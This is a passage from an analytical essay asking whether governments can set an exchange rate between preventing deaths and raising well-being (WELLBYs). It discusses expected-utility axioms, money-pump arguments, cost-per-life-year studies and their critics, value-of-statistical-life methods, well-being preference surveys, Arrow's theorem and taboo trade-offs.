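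- **Continuity:** if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble that is nearly certain to give X rather than Z still beats Y, and one that is nearly certain to give Z is worse than Y.

If her preferences satisfy all four, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

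We can work out the numbers from her choices between gambles. We set the utility of having neither programme at 0 and the utility of W at 1. We then offer the official a choice between S for certain and a gamble that delivers W with probability *p* and neither programme otherwise. When *p* is small, she takes S. If she switches to the gamble at *p* = 0.8, the utility of S is 0.8. If she also counts every prevented death equally and every WELLBY equally, 40 prevented deaths are worth 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000 WELLBYs, and her exchange rate is 200 WELLBYs per prevented death.

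This procedure needs a point at which she switches, which completeness guarantees with help from continuity. An official might instead regard every rate from 150 to 400 as permissible, so that S is worth somewhere between 6,000 and 16,000 WELLBYs to her. She prefers S to the gamble while *p* is below 0.6, but from 0.6 up to certainty she has no preference either way. She isn't indifferent, because she would still have no preference if S were slightly better or worse. Her choices between gambles therefore don't determine a single utility for S.

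Assuming completeness therefore means assuming what defenders of incommensurability deny. The theorem shows that one utility function can describe a person with a complete and orderly ranking, but not that anyone has such a ranking or ought to have one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that people can always decide between two alternatives.

In *Economic Betterment (Value)*, the environmental economist Edward Morey (2017) finds a similar circularity in the argument that people must be able to compare all values because they make choices. Economists who argue this have usually assumed that people choose whatever is best for them overall, which already presupposes a common scale. Morey also points out that a complete ranking need not contain an exchange rate, since a person who always puts one value ahead of another can still rank every pair of options. Continuity excludes such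 rankings, so an economist who wants a finite rate has to assume continuity too.

### Harsanyi's weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a related theorem about groups. Suppose that the preferences of each citizen and of the government satisfy the axioms. Suppose also that the government is indifferent between two options whenever all citizens are, and prefers one whenever some citizens prefer it and the rest are indifferent. Then the government ranks options by a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities.

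The same mathematics works for aims. Imagine one adviser who judges programmes only by the expected number of deaths they prevent and another who judges them only by expected WELLBYs. A government that satisfies the axioms, and sides with either adviser whenever the other is indifferent, must rank programmes by

*a* × deaths prevented + *b* × WELLBYs,

where *a* and *b* are positive. The exchange rate is *a* ÷ *b*. This is a striking result, because nobody put a weighted sum into the assumptions. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights. A government with a rate of 200 and a government with a rate of 300 both satisfy every condition, though the first funds W and the second funds S. And since the government's ranking has to be complete from the outset, the theorem gives no reason to think that a government without a rate has made a mistake.

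Even in Harsanyi's original setting, the weights have no meaning until someone decides how to compare one person's utility with another's. If we double all the numbers in one citizen's utility function and halve her weight, the government's ranking stays the same. Craswell notes that mainstream welfare economists recognise the problem of comparing different people's utilities as a form of incommensurability.

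### A money pump for ministers

Philosophers use money pumps to argue that preferences ought to be complete. Suppose the official has S and can swap it for W. She has no preference between them, so she may swap. She can then swap W for S−, a version of S that prevents 39 deaths. The break-even rate is now 10,000 ÷ 39, or about 256, which is well within her permissible range, so she may swap again. She began with 40 prevented deaths and ends with 39, and has gained nothing in return.

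No official with a fixed rate would make both swaps, because the first requires a rate of at most 250 and the second a rate of at least 256. Broome's ministers made the same mistake when they turned down 41 prevented deaths and later settled for 40.

Nothing forces her to make the second swap, and Gustafsson accepts that this makes the simple pump a poor way to exploit anyone. He also thinks a careful official would refuse the first swap, because it may lead to S−, which is worse than S, and can't lead to anything she prefers to S. He then builds a pump that uses this caution against her. In terms of S and W, ministers hold S and know that four offers will arrive in order. Accepting any offer ends the process.

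1. A version of S that prevents 39 deaths.
2. A version of S that prevents 38 deaths.
3. W, with its 10,000 WELLBYs.
4. A smaller W, with 9,500 WELLBYs. If they refuse this as well, they keep the original S.

The ministers reason backwards. At the fourth offer they have no preference between the smaller W and S, so they might take either. At the third offer they would therefore accept W, because waiting could leave them with the smaller W, which is worse, and couldn't get them anything they prefer to W. That makes the second offer a choice between 38 prevented deaths and W, and again they might take either. So at the first offer they accept 39 prevented deaths, because waiting could leave them with 38 and couldn't get them anything they prefer to 39. They prevent one death fewer than the 40 they could have prevented by refusing every offer.

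This argument is better than the simple pump because each step seems to be required, not merely allowed. But it depends on how cautious the ministers should be about their own later choices. If they are sure they would keep S at the end, it is hard to see what danger they avoid by giving up a life now. Gustafsson answers that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what a person will in fact do later. He adds that taking the smaller W at the fourth offer would not be irrational, since only the options still open should count at that point, a premise he calls decision-tree separability.

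### Past choices and plans

Many people would reject that premise. An official who has given up S for W can refuse S− because she could have had S. Gustafsson regards this as worrying about sunk costs. Once S is gone, she can choose only between W and S−, and she doesn't prefer W. Her earlier choice may have been a mistake, but in his view that gives her no reason to choose differently now.

Another reply, known as resolute choice, is to make a plan and keep to it. Gustafsson examines six versions. In one, people follow a plan even when they would prefer to abandon it, and he thinks that choosing against one's own preference is irrational. In another, people change their preferences to fit the plan. He thinks this version supports his position, because if people have to change their preferences to avoid a loss, there was something wrong with the old ones.

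The version that best suits incomplete preferences requires only that a person follow her plan unless she comes to prefer something else. Ministers who planned to keep S would never have to act against a preference, because they don't prefer W or the smaller W to S. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required following plans in this way, but he can't see what would be irrational about the ministers dropping their plan for something they like no less.

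If he is right, the ministers can avoid the loss by sticking to the plan, but if they had lost a life, they couldn't say which step was irrational. This seems a minor drawback, since voters and auditors judge a government by its whole record and would call the two swaps a blunder even if each looked reasonable at the time. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on artificial agents, also stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems because they need substantive assumptions. It argues that one crucial assumption is probably false. So it is contested whether rationality requires completeness.

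If past choices count, then after choosing W over S the official has to act as if her rate were no higher than 250. A later choice might force her to act as if it were at least 180. After enough choices she would behave almost exactly like someone with a single rate, which critics of incommensurability will like. But where she ends up depends partly on which choices she made when she had no preference. Another official with the same values might have started with S and ended up near 300. Both would be consistent, and their choices wouldn't show that either was wrong.

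### Several utility functions at once

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but without the assumption that people can compare every pair of alternatives. He thought this assumption, completeness, was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, both as a description of people and as a standard for them. Two years later he published a correction because one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger version of an assumption similar to continuity.

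Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, later proved that a set of utility functions takes the place of the single one when preferences are allowed to have gaps. They kept the other standard axioms and assumed that the possible outcomes meet a technical condition, which any finite list of outcomes satisfies. The person likes X at least as much as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility.

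For S and W, two functions are enough, one for each end of the range from 150 to 400. If both rank S above W, so does every rate in between, because the value of S rises linearly with the rate. This is another form of the permissible range in Rabinowicz's model, and it satisfies transitivity and independence. People who call an official irrational for having no single rate can therefore object only to the gap in her preferences.

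An official can also use the set to avoid the simple money pump, by swapping only when every function in it ranks the new option higher. If she holds S, she would then refuse W and never be in a position to accept S−. But this rule favours whatever is already in place. If she had started with W, she would keep W, so whoever wrote last year's budget would decide the outcome. That is uncomfortable for a government, and a reason to want a narrower range of exchange rates even if nobody can prove a single rate correct.

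### Lives lost to inconsistent rates

In the 1990s a group of American researchers tried to measure what inconsistency costs. Tammy Tengs and colleagues, in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), collected published economic analyses of 587 measures that reduce the risk of early death in the United States. They adjusted the estimates to common definitions where they could, and divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year. The typical (median) figures differed widely by field:

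| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

Tengs and John Graham, who ran the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, followed this up in 1996 by studying the 185 measures for which they had national data. They asked experts to what extent each measure was in use and calculated what the same money could achieve if it went to the most cost-effective measures first. Tengs described the results in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), an American think tank. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Reallocating the money would have saved 1,230,000 years of life, a gain that Tengs equated with roughly 60,000 more lives a year. In one of her examples, moving $45,000 from emission controls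 at phosphorus plants to sickle cell screening of newborns would add 192 years of life.

Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder", and the figure of 60,000 lives became famous in Washington. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling, who had submitted testimony on Graham's nomination to oversee federal regulation, attacked the figure in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She found that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental, and that the Environmental Protection Agency had never implemented 79 of those 90. Tengs had testified that the study treated only 20 of the 185 as entirely unused, so it must have counted at least 59 environmental measures as partly in effect although no agency required them. The study therefore "moved" money that probably nobody was spending.

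Tengs replied that, according to experts she had consulted, firms might have adopted some of the measures voluntarily. Heinzerling thought this implausible for such expensive measures, since firms pay for them while the public gets most of the benefit. She also found that some measures were listed more than once. Emission controls at phosphorus plants appeared five times, and arsenic controls at glass plants had two estimates, $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year. The published study didn't state how widely each measure was already used, so she couldn't calculate how much these problems had inflated the result. The figure of 60,000 is therefore better treated as a disputed number from the 1990s than as an estimate of what governments waste today.

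The general point holds despite the criticism. If two measures do nothing except save years of life, paying millions for a year in one place while refusing to pay hundreds in another leads to avoidable deaths. But this comparison uses only one unit, the life-year, so a person who thinks security and well-being have no common measure can accept it. It also doesn't show how much a life-year is worth. In her report for the NCPA, Tengs explained that analysts can work out the most life-years that each level of spending can save, but that the right level depends on how much people are willing to pay for one more. A government that pays up to $100,000 per life-year everywhere is efficient, and so is one that pays up to $600,000.

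The single unit also leaves out some benefits. Heinzerling pointed out that controls on toxic substances prevent non-fatal illnesses and protect ecosystems, and that the studies counted neither. The studies also omitted military spending, one of the most expensive ways of protecting lives. An apparently inconsistent rate may therefore be a consistent rate applied to benefits that the analyst ignored. But phosphorus controls cost $5.4 million per life-year and sickle cell screening $236, so the other benefits would have to be enormous to explain a ratio of more than 20,000 to one.

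Even counting life-years required judgements about value. Tengs and Graham counted years instead of lives, which favours measures that save the young. They also discounted future benefits by 5 per cent for each year of delay, so if a measure saves a 35-year-old who lives to 77, the last year gained counts as only about an eighth of a year. Both decisions lower the estimated benefit of preventing cancer, which mostly kills older people and takes a long time to develop.

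### From a bound to a correct rate

Similarly, the choice of W implies a rate of at most 250 only if the official saw no difference between the programmes apart from deaths and WELLBYs. She may have doubted the estimate of 40 deaths, or her predecessor may have promised W to the towns that would benefit. If she tossed a coin, the result is not evidence of what she values. An economist could still find a rate that fits the toss, but would need a different one if the coin fell the other way next year.

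Even if she weighed nothing but the two quantities, her choice gives only an upper limit on her rate. It fits a rate of 240, a rate of 10, and even the view that preventing deaths has no value. To get a lower limit, we need another case in which she gave up a known number of WELLBYs to prevent deaths, and to get close to a single number, we need many. With each new case, we also have to assume that her rate hasn't changed and doesn't depend on how many deaths are at stake.

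Suppose her record is long and orderly enough to establish a rate of 200. The rate describes how she chooses, so someone could use it to predict what she will do next, but it can't justify what she has done. If she defends W by saying that a prevented death is worth only 200 WELLBYs, and her only evidence for 200 is that she funds programmes like W, her argument is circular. An official who always funded S could defend herself equally well with a rate of 300.

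Craswell builds this point into his definition. He calls two options incommensurable for some purpose when no scale both ranks them completely and justifies choosing the higher one. A complete ranking is easy to produce, since anyone can put a mountain gorge and cheap electricity in alphabetical order. Justifying the choice is harder, and a record of past choices doesn't do it on its own. Neither does a reward model (a program trained to predict which option people will prefer) or an exchange rate that researchers infer from surveys.

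Past choices could still count as evidence if the epistemicists are right and a correct rate exists. If many ministers had studied such cases carefully and independently, and most had acted as though the rate lay between 180 and 220, their agreement would be some reason to think it does. But we would first need grounds for thinking that ministers are good judges of the rate, and nobody has an independent way to check their estimates.

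## Can the exchange rate be measured from what people choose or say?

Ministers' decisions are poor evidence about the exchange rate, partly because ministers mostly trade other people's lives and satisfaction. Economists therefore study the people affected. They estimate how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs, or ask people which of two improvements they would choose. Both methods produce numbers that officials could use to choose between S and W.

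### Wages for dangerous work

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills one more worker in 10,000 each year and pays $900 a year more. If 10,000 people take the riskier job, they earn $9 million a year more between them, and on average one more of them dies. Economists call this $9 million the value of a statistical life:

$900 ÷ (1/10,000) = $9,000,000.

The life is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance who will die. The figure is a rate for small changes in risk, not an amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

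Real jobs differ in many ways, so economists collect data on thousands of workers and fit an equation such as

wage = *a* + *b* × risk of death + effects of education, experience, industry and so on.

The number *b* estimates the extra pay that goes with extra risk when everything else in the equation stays the same. In surveys, researchers instead ask how much people would pay for, say, a safer road that cuts their yearly risk of death from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

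Behind both methods is a simple theory. Let *p* be a worker's chance of dying this year and *y* her income. Let *u*(*y*) be the utility of that income if she lives and *v*(*y*) its utility if she dies and leaves it to her family. Her expected utility is (1 − *p*)*u*(*y*) + *p* *v*(*y*). The pay that exactly makes up for a small extra risk, per unit of risk, is then

[*u*(*y*) − *v*(*y*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*)*u*′(*y*) + *p* *v*′(*y*)],

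where *u*′ and *v*′ are the utility of one more dollar in each case. The top line is how much she loses by dying. The bottom line is what an extra dollar is worth to her on average. A dollar is usually worth less to a rich person, so the formula normally gives the rich a higher value of a statistical life. A poor worker who accepts $300 for the risk may love life as much as anyone and simply need the money more.

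S and W can then be compared in money. If people would pay $3,000 for a year in which they were a tenth of a point more satisfied with life, a WELLBY is worth $30,000. A prevented death is then worth $9,000,000 ÷ $30,000 = 300 WELLBYs, and S is the better programme. If the wage premium were $600 instead of $900, a prevented death would be worth 200 WELLBYs, and W would be better. The ranking changes at a premium of $750.

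Governments use values of this kind, which seem to be the common measure that defenders of incommensurability say doesn't exist. But the wage premium reveals a rate only if workers know the risks and could have taken the safer job. Those who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than others. The calculation also assumes that a dollar is worth the same on both sides. If the $900 comes from roofers and the $3,000 from office workers, the difference in their incomes affects the rate. Even a perfect wage study would measure the risk of accidents at work, while S prevents deaths from attacks, which people may fear more or think the state has a special duty to prevent.

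### Choosing between aspects of life

Researchers can also ask people to trade one part of life directly against another, without involving money. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) builds on a survey of this kind that Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot published in 2014.

The 2014 survey covered 136 aspects of well-being, which the researchers compiled from philosophy, psychology and economics. Respondents made a series of choices between two options that differed in two, three, four or six aspects. One option might make a respondent's health "slightly higher", "somewhat higher" or "much higher" for the next four years, while the other did the same for her family's happiness. Respondents chose for themselves in the personal scenarios and imagined a national vote in the policy scenarios, where the aspects applied to everyone. Of 7,391 Americans who began the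 survey in December 2011, 5,397 finished, and the main analysis used the 4,608 who took at least eight minutes. They resembled the adult population in many respects but were not a random sample.

The researchers then estimated how strongly each aspect affected people's choices. A coefficient of 0.28 means that moving a "much higher" rating from one option to the other shifted the answer, on average, by 28 per cent of the scale from "much prefer Option 1" to "much prefer Option 2". Dividing one aspect's coefficient by another's gives the exchange rate between them.

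| Aspect | Personal coefficient | Rate against life satisfaction | Policy coefficient | Rate against life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety and security | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 1.33 |
| Absence of fear | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| Security about life and the future | 0.33 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 1.28 |
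| Life satisfaction | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The first two rows come closest to security in the sense that matters for S, one for protection and the other for freedom from fear. Financial security is a different thing. When people chose for themselves, an improvement in physical safety was worth nine-tenths of a similar improvement in life satisfaction. When they voted on policy, it was worth a third more. Physical safety was worth slightly more than feeling happy in both settings, at 1.08 and 1.04.

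These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, the policy rate of 1.33 could plausibly lie between about 0.8 and 1.9, and the personal rate between about 0.75 and 1.05. So the survey doesn't show whether people value physical safety more or less than life satisfaction in either setting.

A more basic difficulty is that the size of an improvement had surprisingly little effect on the answers. The researchers estimated that "slightly higher" affected choices three-quarters as much as "much higher". Perhaps people take "slightly" to mean quite a lot, or perhaps the first part of any improvement is worth the most. But the researchers also suggest that respondents may have paid more attention to which option was better on an aspect than to how much better it was. In that case the coefficients measure something like the importance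 of a topic, rather than the value of specific amounts, which an exchange rate requires.

### Points instead of adjectives

The 2025 study dealt with this by using numbers. Respondents first rated each aspect of their lives over the past year from 0, the lowest possible level, to 100, the highest. They then chose between changes of 1 to 8 points from those ratings. For example, someone who had rated her physical safety at 58 and her life satisfaction at 68 might choose between raising her safety to 62 and raising her satisfaction to 73.

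Two versions of the abstract by Benjamin and colleagues give different sample sizes. The May 2025 version gives 3,358 respondents and over a million choices. A later version, on the EconPapers site by June 2026, gives 896 respondents and over half a million choices. The larger sample is everyone who passed the quality checks in the first survey. Only 896 of them later answered questions about all 126 aspects in the analysis, and the estimates are based on their 574,282 choices, or about 640 each. The respondents were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

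The model behind the estimates is short. If one more point of aspect *j* is worth *M*<sub>j</sub> to someone, she should choose a rise of Δ<sub>j</sub> points in *j* over a rise of Δ<sub>k</sub> points in *k* whenever

*M*<sub>j</sub> × Δ<sub>j</sub> > *M*<sub>k</sub> × Δ<sub>k</sub>.

Suppose a respondent prefers 3 points of safety to 5 points of life satisfaction, but prefers 6 points of life satisfaction to 3 points of safety. To her, a point of safety is then worth between 5/3 and 2 points of life satisfaction. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the model adds a random error, which is larger for some respondents than for others.

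Benjamin and colleagues express each aspect's value as a multiple of the average. The health of one's children ranked first, at about 67 times the average. Life satisfaction was worth about twice the average, and the standard survey questions about well-being, including happiness, ranged from about 1.6 to 2 times. A cluster of aspects about financial security averaged 2.70 times. A point of financial security was therefore worth roughly 1.35 points of life satisfaction, or 1.7 points on the lowest-valued standard question. In slides for a 2025 economics conference, Benjamin and colleagues also ranked "your ability to protect your loved ones" ninth of the 126 aspects.

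Even an exact exchange rate between safety and satisfaction points would not settle the choice between S and W, because S is described in deaths rather than safety ratings. Suppose S protects a city of a million people, and a point of safety is worth one point of life satisfaction. Ten points on the 100-point scale equal one on the usual 10-point scale. Raising everyone's safety rating by 0.05 of a point would then be worth 1,000,000 × 0.05 ÷ 10 = 5,000 WELLBYs, and W would win. Raising it by 0.12 would be worth 12,000, and S would win. S cuts each resident's yearly risk of death by 40 in a million, and probably no one could say which of these tiny rating changes corresponds to that.

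### Grapes and watermelons

Benjamin and colleagues say that any comparison between different parts of life requires a common unit. For example, whether people value grapes or watermelons more may depend on whether we compare one grape with one watermelon or a pound of each. For things that people buy, we can compare a dollar's worth of each, but family relationships aren't sold. The main analysis therefore uses points on the respondents' own scales and relies on the respondents to judge how a point of one aspect compares with a point of another.

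As a check, the study repeats the analysis in standard deviations, so that a one-unit rise on any aspect is the same size relative to how much people's ratings of it differ. The order of the 126 aspects hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.992, where 1 would mean an identical order.

That is reassuring about the overall order, but it is weak evidence about the order of two aspects that lie close together. Suppose a point of safety is worth 1.2 points of life satisfaction, and the standard deviations are 15 points for safety and 25 for life satisfaction. One standard deviation of safety is then worth 15 × 1.2 = 18 points of life satisfaction, or 0.72 of a standard deviation. Safety therefore counts for more than life satisfaction when both are measured in points and for less when both are measured in standard deviations, though nobody's preferences have changed. Such reversals barely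 affect the overall order because the aspects range from a small fraction of the average to 67 times the average.

We can't say whether security matters more than well-being until we know how much of each is being compared. A choice between two definite programmes avoids this problem, because 40 deaths and 10,000 WELLBYs are the same amounts whatever units we use to describe them. But "a point of safety" is harder to define than a pound of grapes. If respondents adjust the size of their points until one point of anything feels like a similar improvement, they have already made part of the comparison that the survey was supposed to measure.

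### One rate or many?

In Hebrew University's press release about the study, *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* (2025), the researchers say that people often talk about values "as if they're impossible to compare", but reveal what matters to them when they face a clear choice. The results show that people can answer such questions in an orderly way, but not that people agree.

The study gives each aspect a factor that measures how much respondents differ in valuing it. A factor of 2 means that about two-thirds of people value a point at between half and twice the typical amount. The factors for the standard well-being questions ran from 1.84 to 2.59, and these were among the aspects on which people agreed most. An exchange rate involves two aspects, so it varies more. If both have a factor of 2 and vary independently, the factor for the rate is about 2.7. With that spread around a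 typical rate of 250 WELLBYs per prevented death, two-thirds of people would have rates between about 94 and 666. Some people would choose S and others W, which an average rate would not show.

Most of the variation was within demographic groups. Men and women gave much the same values on average, and so did people with high and low incomes. In the 2014 policy scenarios, political differences were larger. Among the aspects that could apply to either version of the survey or to the nation as a whole, liberals ranked the condition of animals, nature and the environment first, and conservatives ranked it 113th.

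Research with language models also suggests a shared pattern beneath these differences. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to a broadly representative sample of Americans and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. We would expect this if the model comes close to typical tastes, since a typical answer is a better guess than a random stranger's. But that doesn't make the typical answer right for people who differ from it.

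### Answers without consequences

Nobody in either survey received the life they chose. The 2014 researchers accepted that such answers must be somewhat biased. In their results, power over other people and social status both had negative weights, although much other research suggests that people care about status. The researchers suspected that respondents had described the preferences they would like to have.

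This could be an advantage, because many people would rather have a government act on their considered preferences than on their envy. But then someone has to decide which preferences count, and the answer isn't in the survey results.

The 2025 study asked people whether someone might play down how much they wanted an aspect because wanting it looked bad. The answers explained about 15 per cent of the variation between aspects, and correcting for them left the ranking largely intact. The estimates also agreed well with direct ratings, with a correlation of 0.84 when people said how important an aspect was and 0.93 when they said how much they would give up for it. These checks make careless answering an unlikely explanation, but they only compare hypothetical answers with each other. For evidence about real payments, Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment with beef steaks, in which people's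 willingness to pay for small improvements was about the same whether or not they had to hand over the money. People buy steaks far more often than they buy protection from attack, so the result may not apply to security.

### The box for choices that make no sense

Both surveys were designed to get people to choose. The 2014 version had no button for indifference. The 2025 version had a box labelled "This decision does not make sense", which could in principle have recorded cases where people found two aspects incomparable.

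In practice the box recorded other reasons for not choosing. After ticking it, a respondent could say that an aspect didn't apply to her life, that the two aspects were too similar or went hand in hand, or that she was indifferent. She could report that the two couldn't be compared only by writing it under "Other". *Web Appendix for “What Do People Want?”* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the instructions for the follow-up surveys. People had to choose even if they disliked both options, and should tick the box only if they felt strongly that choosing made no sense. The same page included a warning that workers who provided insufficient data might lose access to further paid surveys, so a worker who couldn't compare two aspects had good reason to pick one anyway.

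Suppose one respondent regards every exchange rate between 1 and 2 as reasonable, and picks whichever option she likes when the trade-off falls in that range. Another has a definite rate of 1.4 but often makes mistakes near it. Their choices could look almost the same, and the model would treat both as people with a single rate and some random error. The choices therefore can't show whether there is a single unknown rate, as the epistemicists hold, or a range of permissible rates, as Rabinowicz holds. A survey could do better by offering "neither is better" as an answer, then slightly improving one option and asking the people who gave that answer again.

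If safety and satisfaction go hand in hand, which is one of the reasons listed in the box, a respondent can't easily imagine gaining one while the other stays fixed. The 2014 researchers proposed testing for this overlap by measuring how much of a third aspect, such as health, people would give up for a rise in safety alone, a rise in satisfaction alone, and both together. If the first two are worth 3 and 4 points of health but the pair is worth only 5, people are treating part of the safety as already included in the satisfaction. Applied to security and life satisfaction, the test would give some evidence on whether people regard security as a separate value or as part of well-being.

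### Small changes and large ones

The rates hold only near people's present circumstances. In the 2025 data, people who had less of an aspect usually placed more value on a one-point increase in it. If a country becomes much safer, its citizens should therefore value further safety less, and a rate measured before the change will be out of date.

The 2014 researchers found that with a fixed set of weights, a fall in someone's weighted total means she is worse off, however large the change, but a rise may leave her better or worse off. This assumes that people value each further gain in an aspect less as they get more of it relative to the others. With equal weights, for example, 40 more points of safety and 35 fewer of life satisfaction raise the total by 5. She may still be worse off, because the last few points of safety gained may matter little to her and the last few points of satisfaction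 lost may matter a great deal. The weights therefore produce a complete ranking only for small changes.

This may not matter much for W, because half a point on the 10-point scale is five points on the 100-point scale, which is within the range of changes the survey used. S is small for each resident before the attacks, when it only changes a risk, but enormous for the 40 people who would otherwise die. A survey can't settle whether a government should use the value people put on the risk or consider the losses of those who would die.

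A further limit is that some survey questions about public goods don't ask people to choose for the public. For aspects such as trust in the courts, the instructions for the 2025 follow-up told people to imagine moving with their loved ones to one of two planets, and to ignore everyone else who lived there. If respondents followed those instructions, they left altruism out of the choice, so the low values for these national public goods aren't a sign that altruism counts for less when people have to make trade-offs, which is how Benjamin and colleagues interpret them. In the 2014 policy scenarios, where people voted for the whole nation, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the highest weight of all. An official who wants to know what citizens think the state should do has more reason to use answers to questions like the policy scenarios.

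### From many rates to one

Suppose we know every citizen's ranking of the government's options and want to combine them into one ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of doing this for three or more options meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings and always produces a complete and transitive one.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the government.
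- Whether the government ranks X above Y depends only on how citizens rank those two.
- No single citizen's preferences always prevail.

The proof starts with a group whose members get their way on one pair of options whenever they agree, and shows that the other conditions give the group its way on every pair. It then shows that some smaller part of the group must have the same power. Repeating this step leaves a single person, the dictator that the last condition rules out.

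Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose there is a third programme, P, which protects people's privacy. One citizen ranks the programmes S, W, P, another W, P, S, and a third P, S, W. Two of the three prefer S to W, two prefer W to P, and two prefer P to S, so whichever programme is chosen, a majority prefers another.

The theorem is less of a problem when programmes affect only deaths and WELLBYs. If every citizen has a fixed exchange rate between the two, the majority always sides with the citizen whose rate is in the middle, so no circle can arise. Circles become possible when programmes also affect privacy, fairness or liberty, as most large programmes do.

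Surveys can avoid Arrow's conclusion in another way, because they record how much people want something as well as how they rank it. But we then have to compare one person's gains with another's, and the decision can depend on how we do that. Suppose Ann's rate is 500 WELLBYs per prevented death and Ben's is 100. If we assume that a WELLBY is worth the same to both, we can average the two rates and get 300, so S wins. If we assume instead that preventing a death is worth the same to both, we should average the value of a WELLBY in prevented deaths, which is 1/500 for Ann and 1/100 for Ben. The average is 0.006, so a prevented death is worth about 167 WELLBYs and W wins.

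The 2025 study averages logarithms, which would give Ann and Ben a joint rate of √(500 × 100), or about 224. An advantage of this method is that it gives the same result whichever way round we state the rates. But choosing it is still a decision about how much each person's view should count, and we could not have derived that decision from any survey answer Ann or Ben gave.

### A common currency in the mind

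The psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) that even a single person has no universal scale for comparing options. Most theories of choice assume that the mind converts everything into one such scale, such as utility or happiness. Walasek and Brown think people compare options only with respect to a particular "covering value", which depends on their goals and state at the time. Someone might compare two jobs as ways of earning money on one day and as ways of helping people on another.

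If each covering value only ranks the options, a person who wants an overall ranking faces the same difficulty as the government in Arrow's theorem, with values in place of citizens. Walasek and Brown conclude that the theorem severely limits how rational individual choice can be. They prefer models in which people judge things by their rank among alternatives, or use simple rules, to models in which people maximise a single quantity.

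This would explain why "slightly" and "much" had such similar effects in the 2014 survey, since someone who mainly notices which option is ahead on each aspect doesn't need amounts. But the same survey also contains evidence on the other side. Each aspect had about half as much influence in scenarios with six aspects as in scenarios with two, yet the aspects kept much the same relative weights in personal choices, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.92. For policy choices the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.70, partly because there were fewer data. People seem to have fairly stable rates for their own lives when researchers ask in a fixed format. The rates are more stable than we would expect if people made them all up on the spot, though less stable than if people used a common currency.

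### Trades that people refuse

Some people refuse to give a rate. In *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock trace such refusals to the different ways people relate to one another. Friends share, soldiers obey, neighbours take turns and traders set prices. People become angry when someone applies the rules of trade to a relationship that has different rules, for instance by offering to pay a friend for dinner.

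Tetlock and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2000. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They judged him harshly if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after deliberating for a long time than if he did so at once. When he had to choose between two boys who both needed a transplant, long deliberation counted in his favour. Participants accepted a choice between lives but were offended by weighing a life against money.

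The choice between S and W could fall on either side of this line. It sounds like a taboo trade when described as 40 lives against half a point of satisfaction. If the description says that W's money goes to treating severe depression, the choice sounds more like the one between the two boys. The numbers of deaths and WELLBYs might be the same in both descriptions, so changing a few words in a survey could change both the rate and the number of refusals.

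Economists reply that refusing to weigh lives against other goods doesn't protect anyone. The million dollars that saves one boy might have paid for nurses or equipment that would have saved several other patients, whom the participants never read about. A government that won't discuss how much safety is worth still spends a limited sum on it, and somebody loses out. This is a strong reply to people who think refusing keeps them free of blame, and it gives officials good reason to describe the patients affected by either choice before asking the public for a judgement.

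Some people refuse to make the trade at all, and a researcher must decide how to treat their answers. If she leaves them out, the average rate describes only those who were willing to trade. If she records a refusal as an infinite value for life, one such answer makes the average infinite. She could use the median, which a few refusals hardly change, but that treats the refusers as people with very high rates, when they reject having any rate.

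## How do governments set the rate when they have to choose?

A researcher can leave people who refuse to trade out of her average, but a government has to pass a budget. That budget gives definite sums to security and well-being whether or not anyone has stated a rate. In 1940 the American political scientist V. O. Key complained that writers on budgeting had studied how to prepare a budget but neglected the basis on which a government should "allocate X dollars to activity A instead of activity B". As *A Century of Public Budgeting Reform* recounts, Key thought that neither economic theory nor a theory based only on the relative power of interest groups could settle the question. He described it as a choice between ends "lacking a common denominator", which made it a problem for political philosophy.

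Officials can try to discover the rate through research, treating it as a fact. They can stipulate it, with someone in authority picking a number that everyone else uses. Or they can negotiate it among people who want different things. Most official rates combine these methods.

### Programme budgeting in the Pentagon and beyond

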